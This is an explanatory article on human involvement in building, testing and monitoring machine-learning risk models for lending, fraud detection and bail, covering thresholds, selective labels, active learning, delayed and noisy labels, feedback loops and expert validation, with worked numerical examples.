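# Human-in-the-loop design in building and testing machine-learning models for risk decisions

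## Risk models and the people around them

A risk decision depends on how likely something bad is to happen. A bank considering a loan wants to know whether the applicant will repay. A judge setting bail wants to know whether the defendant will be arrested again before trial, and hospitals and child-protection agencies face similar questions about injury. Nobody knows the answer when the decision is made, so many institutions rely on a risk model, a computer program that estimates the probability of the bad outcome from records of past cases. People prepare the records, test the model, examine its scores and sometimes depart from them. Engineers, vendors and regulators call much of this involvement "human in the loop", though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

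A risk model converts features into a risk score. Features are the facts about a case that the institution has on file when it decides, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The institution then picks a threshold, the score at which the decision changes from approve to refuse. The outcome is what happens afterwards, either repayment or default.

To build the model, developers need past cases with answers attached, called labels. A label may be an outcome (this borrower stopped paying in month nine) or somebody's judgement (an investigator marked this payment as fraud), which can be wrong. Developers fit the model to some of the cases, the training data, and hold back the rest as test data. A model can match its training cases closely by picking up coincidences in them, so only the test data give a fair idea of how it will do on new applicants.

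### A lender's month

A hypothetical lender scores 10,000 applications a month. If it lent to everyone, 800 applicants would default. It approves the 7,000 with the lowest risk scores, and 280 of those default.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6,720 | 280 | 7,000 |
| Refused | 2,480 | 520 | 3,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The 280 defaulters the lender approved are false negatives, because the model rated them safe. The 2,480 good borrowers it refused are false positives. These two errors rarely cost the same. Suppose a default loses the lender €5,000 and a repaid loan earns it €500, so that one bad loan wipes out the profit on ten good ones. For an applicant whose probability of default is p, the expected gain from lending is 500(1 − p) − 5,000p, which is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. A lender interested only in profit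 should set its threshold there, provided the scores are accurate as probabilities. If it also approved the next 500 applicants in order of score, 50 of whom would default, it would earn €225,000 from the 450 who repay and lose €250,000 on the rest.

If each good loan earned €1,000 instead, the break-even point would rise to about 16.7%, and the lender would approve many more applicants with the same scores. The threshold therefore depends on someone's judgement of how bad each kind of error is, and the errors also harm people other than the lender. A refused applicant who would have repaid goes without the loan. In a bail hearing, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble.

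The middle row of that table can include the figures 520 and 2,480 only because the example is invented. A real lender could not fill in that row, because refused applicants have no loan to repay or default on. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and it makes models harder to train and test.

Real lending is also more complicated than a single cut-off. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 experts, ten of them employees of lending institutions, about German consumer loans of up to roughly a million euros. The bank's system combines its own rating, based on income, spending and account history, with an outside score, usually from the credit bureau Schufa. Staff see the result as a traffic light, and should generally approve on green and reject on red. On yellow, the loan officer contacts a risk analyst, who considers further criteria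 and can decide largely independently of the system. The invented lender might show green for 6,500 applications and red for 2,500, and pass the remaining 1,000 to analysts. If the analysts approved half, total approvals would stay at 7,000. Staff who worked with the lights every day called them AI, but managers told the interviewers that these systems run on fixed rules and use no machine learning.

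### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

In computer science, "human in the loop" usually refers to people whose input changes the model. Züger and colleagues treat this as the original, technical meaning, which later spread to law. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) sorts the techniques by who controls the learning. In active learning, the system controls it by selecting unlabelled cases, typically the ones it is least certain about, and sending them to a person to label. In interactive machine learning, people frequently supply information and the model changes in response. In machine teaching, an expert in the subject runs the process and needs no machine-learning skill. At the lender, active learning software might select 200 old files from near the threshold and send them to an analyst to label, without the analyst ever having to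 handle a live application.

Lawyers and regulators usually use "human in the loop" to mean a person who must act before a decision takes effect. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A compulsory signature meets this definition even if it has become routine, so the definition doesn't establish whether the person's involvement does any good. European law also considers how much the person relies on the system. Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Züger and colleagues report that, in the Schufa case, the European Court of Justice held that a process involving a person can still count as solely automated if that person's decision draws strongly on the system's output.

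Which meaning of "human in the loop" is older depends on the field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes three traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, human input feeds further training. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues object that a deployed decision system contains no loop, but the phrase is too well established to avoid.

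*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which software drives the decision and people guide or correct it, and proposes "AI in the loop" for those in which a person decides with software's help. Among its examples from finance, fraud detection is human-in-the-loop, since software flags transactions and people confirm them, while investment advice is AI-in-the-loop. This distinction affects testing. The model's accuracy may be an adequate measure when software drives the decision, but when a loan officer decides, an evaluation has to measure how well the officer and the model perform together.

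### On the loop and over the loop

Many institutions cannot afford to have someone approve every case. The European Commission's expert group accepted as much in its 2019 guidelines: according to Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor necessarily desirable. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish two looser arrangements from approval case by case, and name a characteristic way in which each fails. Applied to the lender, their scheme looks like this:

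| Position | What the person does | At the lender | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | An analyst signs off every yellow-light loan | Rubber-stamping when volume is high |
| On the loop | Monitors and steps in on exceptions | Green-light loans go out unless a supervisor stops one | Fading vigilance, too many alerts |
| Over the loop | Sets aims and checks totals | A credit committee sets the threshold and reads the monthly default figures | Harm to individuals comes to light late |

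The difference between being in the loop and on the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. If an analyst on the yellow-light desk goes home early, those loans wait until morning, but the green-light loans still go out if their supervisor leaves early. Baum and Laux call the supervisor's position a switch rather than a gate, and point out that this difference appears as just one more step on a well-known scale of automation levels.

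Sources use "over the loop" differently. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's data-protection regulator revised in 2020, treats it as the same thing as "on the loop". DBS, a Singaporean bank, followed that usage for its anti-money-laundering model. According to Computer Weekly's *Singapore updates model AI governance framework*, the model picks out suspicious transactions and staff can intervene when necessary. Darapaneni and colleagues would call that "on the loop". Baum and Laux have no separate "over" category either, and count weekly audits and limits fixed in advance as forms of "on". The distinction is still worth keeping, because a supervisor who can stop one loan catches different mistakes from a committee that sees only monthly totals.

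One firm can use several of these arrangements at once. The Singapore framework describes Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions with regulatory reporting. Suade keeps people in the loop for decisions because interpreting the results takes expertise and a wrong recommendation could be expensive. It keeps people over the loop for tuning the model. The default setting favours false positives over false negatives, but people can adjust it because some customers prefer the reverse. The framework also allows for no human oversight of individual decisions ("out of the loop"), which can suit an online shop recommending food. It suggests choosing among the options by the probability and severity of harm.

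### Where people stand, stage by stage

Built In, a technology-industry publication, describes four stages at which people are involved: training, testing, deployment and monitoring. During training, the lender's staff choose which past loans to include, label the doubtful ones and remove corrupt records. During testing, developers compare scores with outcomes in the held-back loans, and credit experts look for kinds of applicant the model handles badly. Once the model is in use, analysts take the yellow-light cases, and some staff have authority to override a recommendation. Monitoring means comparing predicted defaults with actual ones and deciding when to change the model or stop using it.

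The German interviews identified more people involved than this outline suggests. Management sets the rules behind the traffic light, IT staff implement them, and internal and external auditors examine the results. Before any score exists, front-desk advisers help applicants enter their finances correctly. One banker complained that online application forms have no free-text field, so anything outside the set questions goes unrecorded. When someone applies online without an adviser, the applicant may be the only person who can make sure the facts are right. Züger and colleagues described several interlocking loops instead of one, so saying that there is a human in the loop means little without specifying which human is involved, at which stage, and what they have the power to change.

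### Three premises

The usual case for human involvement contains three separate premises.

One argument for human-in-the-loop design is that people give an institution real-time control over the data from which its model learns. Built In promises that workers can provide "immediate and constant feedback". Compare the Cloud's *How 'human-in-the-loop' will triumph in 2018*, an industry opinion piece, describes people training, tuning and testing models in a "virtuous circle", though it concedes that labellers are expensive and vary in quality and judgement. WatersTechnology's *Datactics Takes 'Human-in-the-Loop' Approach to Machine Learning* describes how a Belfast data-quality firm applies the approach to record-matching software for customer and money-laundering checks. An analyst can correct a label immediately, but defaults take months to appear, so immediate feedback is mostly opinion.

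A further premise is that people keep the risk profile current, but software does most of the updating in vendors' products. "Risk profile" can mean the estimate for a customer or the estimate of how the model itself is performing, and vendors mostly mean the customer. FICO's *How Dynamic Profiles Turn Transaction Signals Into Real-Time Customer Intent* gives the example of someone who, over two weeks, logs in less, fails more authentication attempts and shifts towards larger cash withdrawals. Together these signs may point to financial stress or a scam, though each is ambiguous alone. Facctum's *Dynamic Risk Scoring for Adaptive Compliance Decisions* presents near-real-time scoring as an alternative to "infrequent manual reassessment". People still have a role in Youverify's *What Is Dynamic Risk Assessment*, where crossing a "soft" threshold sends the case to a human reviewer, while crossing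 a "hard" one triggers automatic action. They have a clearer job with the model's own profile, where somebody has to watch for drift, a change over time in the cases or in how their features relate to outcomes.

The remaining premise is that human review improves decisions. Chen Zhang, chief technology officer of the voice-technology company RAIN, told Built In that people handle cases where a model is not confident enough and override its mistakes. Regulators rely on this premise too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that the EU's AI Act makes effective human oversight a primary safeguard, including the ability to reverse or disregard a system's output. But Built In also notes that people make errors, cost money and slow things down.

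The premises about data control and current profiles come mainly from vendors and consultancies, which have products and services to sell. Researchers seldom test either premise as a whole, but they do test parts, such as whether expert labels improve a model or how soon monitoring detects a change. They have tested the premise about review more directly, in experiments and in the records of lenders, courts and public agencies.

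A system can satisfy one of these premises and fail another. Suppose the lender's analysts, reviewing yellow-light files, replace 50 future defaulters with 50 borrowers who repay. At the costs given earlier, that is worth €275,000 a month. If nobody records the analysts' reasons or feeds their findings back, the lender makes better decisions but has no more control over its data than before. The lender could also update the model every week with the analysts' corrections while the analysts approve every file that shows green. Their review would then add nothing to the green-light decisions. If the corrections are wrong, people still control the data, but the model gets worse.

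## Controlling the data a model learns from

Data control is people's power over the cases a model learns from. People choose which cases to label, label them, correct wrong records and exclude records that don't belong. At the hypothetical lender, an analyst might fix an income typed with an extra zero, or delete test applications that the IT department left in the database.

The corrected income doesn't affect other applicants' scores until developers retrain the model, because a conventional risk model is a fixed formula between training runs. Even then, the new version may be worse than the old one, depending on whether the analyst was right and which files the analyst happened to look at.

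Somebody also has to decide what the label should measure. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a widely used healthcare algorithm for identifying patients with high needs. It used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, and it favoured white patients over Black patients. Correcting every cost record would not have fixed the scores, because the label measured cost rather than need.

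### Choosing which cases to label

Labels cost money when a person has to produce them, and active learning is a way to get by with fewer. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe it as a repeating cycle:

1. Selection: software scores the unlabelled cases and picks as many as the analysts have time for.
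2. Querying: the analysts investigate those cases and label them.
3. Training: developers add the new labels to the training data and refit the model.

Before there are any labels, the first batch has to come from random picks or from a method that works without labels.

Uncertainty sampling is a common rule for the selection step. The model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the software picks the cases with scores closest to 0.5. Of four files with scores of 0.03, 0.46, 0.71 and 0.98, the analyst would get the 0.46 file first and the 0.71 file next. A label for the 0.98 file would probably confirm the model's prediction and leave the model almost unchanged, whereas either label for the 0.46 file would shift it.

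The midpoint, 0.5, isn't always the right target. The lender's threshold is 9.1%, so its doubtful applicants have scores near 0.091, and a file at 0.5 is a clear refusal. The 50 most uncertain cases may also be nearly identical, so some software selects different kinds of case.

How much labour active learning saves depends on how rare the bad outcome is. *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Lorenz, Silva and colleagues, 2020) used 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from Elliptic, a company that detects crime in cryptocurrencies. Of these, 2% were labelled "illicit", 21% were labelled "licit", and the rest had no label. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on all 29,894 labels from the earlier period. On the 16,670 labelled transactions from the later period, it reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and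 combines the share of flagged transactions that are illicit with the share of illicit transactions that the model flags. The researchers then hid the training labels and revealed them 50 at a time, as though an analyst had just supplied them. With 1,500 labels, about 5% of the training labels, the model reached 0.82.

The selection rule accounts for only part of the result, since 1,500 random labels gave 0.78. Roughly one labelled transaction in ten was illicit, so a random 1,500 would contain about 150 illicit examples. When the researchers removed illicit transactions until they made up 2% and then 0.5% of the data, active learning's advantage over random selection grew. At 0.5%, a random 1,500 would contain only seven or eight illicit examples. More labels did not always help. With XGBoost, another tree-based model, one selection method reached 0.80 with 1,500 labels but only 0.64 with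 3,000. The simulated analysts answered at once and never made a mistake, so a real compliance team should expect to need more than 5%.

### Why fraud desks check the riskiest cards

Rarity favours active learning over random picks, but it also makes the usual uncertainty rule a poor guide. In the card data that Carcillo and colleagues studied, only 0.13% of cards were fraudulent. They worked out how that share varied with the model's score, which shows what a day of 100 checks would turn up:

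| Cards the analysts check | Share fraudulent | Frauds expected in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 0.13% | 0.13 |
| Scores from 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.35% | 0.35 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 23.33% | 23 |
| Scores above 0.99 | 61.90% | 62 |

An analyst who followed the uncertainty rule would phone nearly 300 cardholders to find one fraud. This is because developers often balance the training data until frauds and genuine payments are equally common, since a model trained on the raw mix could do well by labelling every payment genuine. In a model trained on balanced data, a score of 0.5 means roughly that the payment's features are as common among frauds as among genuine payments. The payment is therefore about as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment, which is almost certainly genuine.

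Fraud desks check the highest-scoring transactions because the phone call that produces the label also stops the fraud, so a bank can't use many calls on cases that would only help train the model. Carcillo and colleagues took this practice as their baseline and tried to improve on it, using 12 million transactions from the payment company Worldline, about 200,000 a day for 60 days. They allowed 100 checks a day and repeated each run 20 times.

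Using five of the daily checks on random payments lowered precision, the share of the 100 alerts that were frauds. Using them on uncertain payments brought no improvement. About 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so five random checks a day should find one fraud every 100 days, but the data covered only 60 days. The trial was therefore too small to show whether random checks can discover a new kind of fraud that the model scores as safe.

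The most useful addition to the training data in this trial required no work from analysts. Each day the researchers took 1,000 random transactions that nobody had checked and labelled them genuine, which raised precision by 5.84%. About two of those labels would have been wrong, but the rest gave the model examples of ordinary payments, which analysts who check only the riskiest cases never supply. The gain was largest when the presumed-genuine payments made up 2% of the day's transactions, and adding many more reduced it. In a second test, which counted cards instead of transactions, the best version of the method improved precision by 3.21%.

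### How long a label takes

Feedback is not immediate, because time passes between the score, the analyst's verdict and the outcome. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured some of these delays in a working system. The software has about 100 milliseconds to score a payment in progress. Banks tune this stage to avoid blocking genuine customers, so it misses much of the fraud. Slower models then examine completed payments and send alerts to investigators. Only 1% of the fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days. Cardholders report some frauds weeks later.

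| | Card payment | Loan at the hypothetical lender |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Within about 100 milliseconds | When the application arrives |
| Analyst's verdict | Minutes to several days, for alerts only | Hours or days, for yellow-light files only |
| Outcome | Days or weeks, if the cardholder disputes the payment | Months for a default, the full term for complete repayment |
| If nothing happens | The bank counts the payment as genuine after, say, a month | The lender must choose a date on which to count the loan as good |

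A model learns nothing from a blocked payment until somebody establishes whether it was fraudulent, although control over decisions can be immediate. Software can refuse a payment in a fraction of a second, and an investigator who confirms a fraud can block the card on the spot. Investigators can also write a rule that refuses a certain kind of payment from then on.

Loan defaults can take long enough to appear that they distort the training labels. Suppose a lender makes 7,000 loans in a month and 280 eventually default, 70 of them in the first six months. A developer who retrains the model at six months and labels all the other loans as good will record a default rate of 1% instead of the true 4%, and the training data will include 210 future defaulters as examples of safe borrowers. Waiting two years would correct most of those labels, but the model would then be learning from people who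 applied two years ago.

Lenders can shorten the wait for labels by using an earlier sign of trouble than default. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Home Credit records in which the label marks applicants who paid one of their first instalments late by more than a set number of days. This label is available much sooner than a default label, but it also covers people who later catch up. The study also uses records of 36-month loans from the American lender Lending Club, which are labelled by default.

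*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites experiments by Parreira and Prati on eleven datasets with seven lengths of label delay, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew. The framework also distinguishes late labels from skewed ones. If neither the delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the model or on the answer, a running estimate of accuracy is only out of date. If cases that the model rejects never get a label, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer won't correct it.

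A delay before the investigator's verdict does have one use, since it lets a model consider payments made after the suspect one. Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 90% of cards were used for another payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% for at least three more. A purchase in a foreign country, for example, looks less suspicious once several others have followed in the same area. On a dataset of over 30 million transactions, a model that used payments from before and after the suspect one outperformed a model that used only earlier payments. Later payments can help a bank order its queue of alerts better, but they can't help with the decision it must make within 100 milliseconds.

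### Recent verdicts and late outcomes

Labels for card fraud arrive at different times, but much early research assumed that each payment's label arrived the same day. Working with Worldline, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, modelled this more realistically and tested their model on more than 75 million online transactions from three years. In the model, software ranks each day's payments and investigators check the riskiest. When investigators contact a cardholder, they go through all the card's recent payments, so one call can produce several labels. Labels for the remaining payments arrive after a fixed delay. If the delay is 30 days, developers who retrain on the evening of 31 March have full labels up to 1 March and only the investigators' verdicts for the rest of the month.

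Pooling the two kinds of label would waste the recent ones. At the volumes in the study by Carcillo and colleagues, a day's delayed labels cover 200,000 payments, while the investigators' verdicts come from 100 cards. The verdicts are also a peculiar sample, since almost every payment among them looked suspicious to somebody or something. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) had already found that it worked best to train one classifier on the verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then combine their scores:

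combined score = w × (score from delayed labels) + (1 − w) × (score from verdicts)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose fraudsters adopt a new trick in mid-March. The classifier trained on delayed labels has no examples of it and scores such a payment 0.20, while the one trained on verdicts has a few and scores it 0.80. With w at 0.5, the combined score is 0.50, which may be high enough to send the payment to an investigator two weeks before the delayed labels arrive.

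Card-fraud detection best supports the claim that people give an institution nearly real-time control over its data. Even here, developers usually retrain the classifier once a day, and it can learn about a new type of fraud only if some of the fraudulent payments rank high enough for someone to check them. Fraud investigators can also get closer to an actual outcome than loan analysts can, because they can ask the cardholder, who normally knows whether the payment was theirs. A loan analyst can phone an applicant too, but the applicant doesn't know whether they will lose their job later, so the analyst's verdict is still a forecast.

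### Correcting and excluding records

Correcting a record after the lending decision can make the training data misleading. Suppose a borrower's file said he was employed, he defaulted, and a collections officer then discovered that he had been out of work when he applied. If officers overwrite entries like this one, the training data will show a strong link between unemployment and default. Live applications will still contain false statements about jobs, because nobody corrects them until the borrower defaults. The model will therefore perform worse on real applicants than on the corrected records. The lender should keep the original entry, add the correction with its date, and train the model on the facts that were on file at the time of the decision.

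Excluding records can also make a model worse. Carcillo and colleagues tested this with false alarms, the payments that the model ranked as risky but investigators found to be genuine. They kept 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the false alarms in the training data, and every version did worse than keeping them all. False alarms don't represent ordinary customers' payments, because the model ranked all of them as risky, but they can still carry information about genuine payments that resemble fraud.

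*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) presents a way to correct a model without waiting for it to be retrained. It uses PatchCore, software that finds defects in photographs of factory products. PatchCore keeps a memory of small patches from pictures of sound products. For a new picture, it measures how far each patch lies from the nine most similar patches in the memory, and the largest of these distances becomes the picture's score. If an inspector says that a flagged product is sound, the software adds patches from that picture to the memory, and similar products immediately get lower scores.

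The researchers started with memories built from ten pictures per product. Corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector with a full training set, and significantly improved results for 12 of 15 products without harming any. On detectors that already had a full memory, adding every patch from a corrected picture often made results worse, so the researchers added only patches that differed enough from those already stored. Picking pictures at random for correction worked as well as picking uncertain ones. The software took its corrections from the known answers instead of a real inspector, and the researchers expect wrong corrections to do the most damage when the memory is small.

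Banks should be careful about borrowing the idea. Nearly all the benefit came from showing the detector more sound products, while correcting missed defects did almost nothing. That suits a factory, where a cracked part looks different from a sound one. Lorenz and colleagues tried seven methods for detecting unusual transactions in the Bitcoin data, and all did badly. With 5% of transactions flagged, the best reached an F1 of 0.11, against 0.82 for the trained model, because the illicit transactions resembled ordinary ones. Quick corrections of this kind might reduce false alarms at a bank, but they probably wouldn't reveal a launderer who takes care to behave like other customers.

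### Scoring risk without labels

Yang and colleagues use no training labels. Their system, JevRisk, uses Jev, a language model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns the probability that the answer to a question about a written case is "yes". Ordinary code first checks for the warning signs that regulators list, such as a cash deposit of $10,000 or more. Jev then receives the results with the customer's profile and a summary of the account activity. It returns the probability that the customer's occupation is high-risk in itself and the probability that the customer is high-risk, and JevRisk multiplies the two.

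Two loan applicants from the study show what this can add. Both had paid at least one earlier instalment late, so a count of warning signs gave them the same rating. For a 53-year-old labourer, one year into his job, Jev returned 0.52 for difficulty in repaying and 0.36 for the occupation, a product of 0.187. For a state employee with 13 years' service, it returned 0.20 and 0.05, a product of 0.010. Only the labourer ran into payment difficulties, but the pair was chosen as an illustration and proves little.

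The wider test used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guesswork gives 0.5. The researchers compared JevRisk with three kinds of model trained on labelled customers:

| Data | JevRisk, no labels | Best trained model, 300 labels | Best trained model, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering risk | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.923 |
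| Home Credit loans | 0.628 | 0.587 | 0.640 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.651 | 0.597 | 0.630 |

The best trained model overtook JevRisk at 3,000 labels on money laundering and Home Credit, and at 10,000 on Lending Club. An established lender with years of repayment records therefore has little reason to stop using them. JevRisk has more to offer a bank with a new product and no history. Scoring all 307,511 Home Credit applicants with it would cost about $15.

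The highest figure, 0.923, needs the most caution because the money-laundering data are synthetic and their labels are a bank's own risk ratings. It measures agreement with the bank rather than success at finding launderers. On real loans, where the labels came from borrowers' behavior, JevRisk put a good and a bad applicant in the right order less than two-thirds of the time.

Working without training labels also changes what staff can control. They can choose the warning signs, set their limits and reword the questions, but they can't find and correct the example that led Jev to rate an occupation as risky. Jev's answers may also change when the provider releases a new version. Yang and colleagues did not test for bias between protected groups, and they note that a bank would still need labels to check the system on its own customers.

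### What wrong labels do to a model

Suppose labels come from analysts' judgement, and analysts mistakenly mark a share a of good cases as bad and a share b of bad cases as good. A case whose true probability of being bad is p will then carry a bad label with probability

a + (1 − a − b)p

If a is 2% and b is 10%, a model trained on these labels will estimate a 9.04% risk for an applicant whose true default risk is 8%. The lender's threshold of 9.1% will exclude everyone whose true risk is above about 8.1%, including some applicants who would have been profitable. Collecting more labels of the same quality won't help, since the model would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely.

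Applicants stay in the right order if the errors affect everyone equally, but some groups may be mislabeled more often than others. If analysts distrust the self-employed and wrongly mark 6% of the good ones as bad, a self-employed applicant with a true risk of 8% will appear to have a risk of 12.7%. The lender will refuse that person and approve an employee who is equally likely to default.

Labeling good cases as bad does the most harm when bad cases are rare. Suppose analysts label 100,000 random payments, 200 of which are fraudulent. If they catch 90% of the frauds and wrongly mark 1% of the genuine payments as fraud, they will produce 180 correct fraud labels and 998 false ones. About 85% of the payments labeled as fraud in the training data will be genuine, even though the analysts labeled about 99% of all payments correctly.

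Overrides can introduce errors of this kind on a large scale. At the lender, analysts refuse 500 of the 1,000 yellow-light files each month. Suppose 75 of those applicants would have defaulted. If a developer records all 500 refusals as defaults, the training data will mislabel the 425 applicants who would have repaid. With the 280 real defaults, the data will then contain 780 default labels, more than half of them false. The retrained model will partly predict analysts' refusals as well as defaults.

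If an analyst overrides the model and wrongly refuses a loan, nothing that happens later will expose the mistake, because the applicant has no loan to repay. An analyst who overrides the model to approve a loan will eventually find out whether it was repaid. The reason for an override can also get lost. If an analyst refused someone because of a remark on the phone, the training data will include the refusal but not the remark, and the model will link the refusal to whatever is on file, perhaps the applicant's postcode.

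### When a model's advice returns as a label

A feedback loop arises when a model's advice influences the labels it is later trained on. Baumann classifies such loops and explains how they can amplify bias over time.

Assume that each version of a model wrongly flags 5% of good cases through fresh mistakes. Reviewers accept 80% of the wrong flags and record those cases as bad, and the next version repeats every mistake recorded in this way. If f is the current share of good cases that the model wrongly flags, the share after the next update is

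5% + 0.8f

The error rate rises from 5% to 9%, then 12.2% and 14.8%, and approaches 25%. It would level off at 10% if reviewers accepted only half of the wrong flags, and rise by five points with every update if they accepted all of them. These figures are pessimistic, because real models won't repeat every recorded mistake, but they show how much the error rate depends on whether reviewers check the advice. The institution may not notice the problem, because reviewers who accept 80% of the wrong flags record only a fifth of them as errors. When the true rate is 25%, the institution's records will show 5%.

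George Adam and colleagues simulated a loop of this kind for clinical models in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). The models got worse when their predictions influenced the labels in later training data.

A feedback loop can also make a model underestimate risk. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. The records will show ten deteriorations among the 100 patients. A developer who retrains on those records without accounting for the treatment will get a model that puts such patients' risk at 10%, and staff who trust the new score may stop treating them.

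In a third kind of loop, the choice of which cases to review shapes the training data. Fraud investigators check the payments that the current model ranks as riskiest, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that these payments therefore differ systematically from those the next model will have to score. If the model gives a new fraud a low score, investigators won't check it. Unless a cardholder complains, the bank will label the payment as genuine after a month and use that label to train the next model.

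Good record-keeping prevents some of this damage. A lender can store the outcome, the analyst's opinion and the override in separate fields, each with its date, along with the score the analyst saw and any action that followed. Developers can then train the model on outcomes where they exist and decide openly how to handle cases without them.

Other remedies cost more. Analysts can label some cases before they see the model's score. In the calculation above, training only on these labels would keep the error rate at 5%, but the lender would have to pay analysts to judge cases without the model's help. Random checks of cases that the model scores as safe can reveal frauds that it misses. When fraud is rare, these checks find very few, as the five daily checks at Worldline would have, so a bank has to run many of them or continue them for a long time.

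In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that developers use human judgement more selectively, learning from experts' decisions in the kinds of case where experts consistently agree and from observed outcomes elsewhere. That would keep many of the lender's doubtful refusals out of the training data, because analysts are most likely to disagree on yellow-light files. It offers less protection if all the analysts saw the same model score first, since they may agree with one another only because each agreed with the model.

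## Testing a model with experts before it is used

Developers usually take training data and test data from the same records, so a labelling mistake tends to appear in both. If a lender recorded its analysts' refusals as defaults, a model could learn to predict refusals, and the test would count those predictions as correct. Software can quickly compare scores with labels, but it takes someone who knows the business to notice that the labels are wrong, or that the data contain hardly any applicants of a certain kind.

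### What people can check

The experts' most basic job is to check the test labels. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 old loans, 50 of them marked as defaults. A credit officer reviews the 50 files and finds that ten of the borrowers had paid on time, but their payments were misrouted when the lender changed its account numbers. The model flags 32 of the 40 real defaulters and none of the other ten. Correcting the labels raises the measured share of defaulters it catches from 64% to 80%.

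The officer should recheck the files where the model and the label disagree, and also a random sample of the files where they agree. If only the disagreements are rechecked, every correction raises the model's measured accuracy, because nobody looks at the wrong labels that match a wrong score.

Experts can also write cases that the records lack, such as a seasonal worker who earns a year's income in five months or a nurse just back from parental leave. Invented applicants have no repayment outcomes to compare with the model's predictions, and an expert can't supply the exact probability of repayment. But she can write two applications that are identical except for income, and object if the one with the higher income gets the higher risk score. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller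 of the Currency, advises banks to try extreme input values to find where a model stops working. It also treats a large change in output after a small change in inputs as a possible sign of an unstable model.

Cases written by experts can reveal a fault but not how common it is. A model that fails 10 of 50 invented cases won't necessarily be wrong about 20% of real applicants, since the experts wrote the cases to be hard.

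A model's errors on real test data often cluster. Suppose its scores imply ten defaults among 200 newly self-employed borrowers, but 24 of the borrowers defaulted. Chance alone would usually produce between four and 16 defaults. Software can find such a group, but a credit officer may know the reason, perhaps that accounts from a first year in business leave out a tax bill due in the second. That explanation would point developers to a missing feature. But they should test it on fresh loans, because anyone who searches through 100 groups should expect about five to look unusual by chance.

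People also have to judge whether the model predicts the right thing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk tools that criminal courts use to predict rearrest, failure to appear or a new conviction. These outcomes aren't interchangeable. Rearrest depends partly on where the police patrol, and a defendant who misses a hearing because the bus broke down may be no danger to anyone. A test on held-out data can show how well a model predicts rearrest, but not whether rearrest should decide who goes to jail. Similarly, the healthcare algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need could have passed a held-out test on cost.

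Choosing a measure also requires judgement. Accuracy is misleading for rare outcomes such as fraud or reoffending, so researchers often report AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Very few validation studies report calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to reoffend. A lender needs both measures. If a model reported half of each applicant's true probability of default, its AUC would be unaffected, but a threshold of 9.1% would let in applicants whose true risk was as high as 18.2%.

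### When two experts disagree

For some tests there is no outcome to compare with, so experts' labels have to serve as the standard. The lender should then find out how far its experts agree with each other. Suppose two of them separately label the same 200 cases:

| | Expert B: risky | Expert B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: risky | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Expert A: safe | 20 | 130 | 150 |
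| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agree on 160 cases, or 80%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled files without reading them. Each expert marks 25% of cases as risky and 75% as safe, so by chance they would agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the experts covered:

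kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

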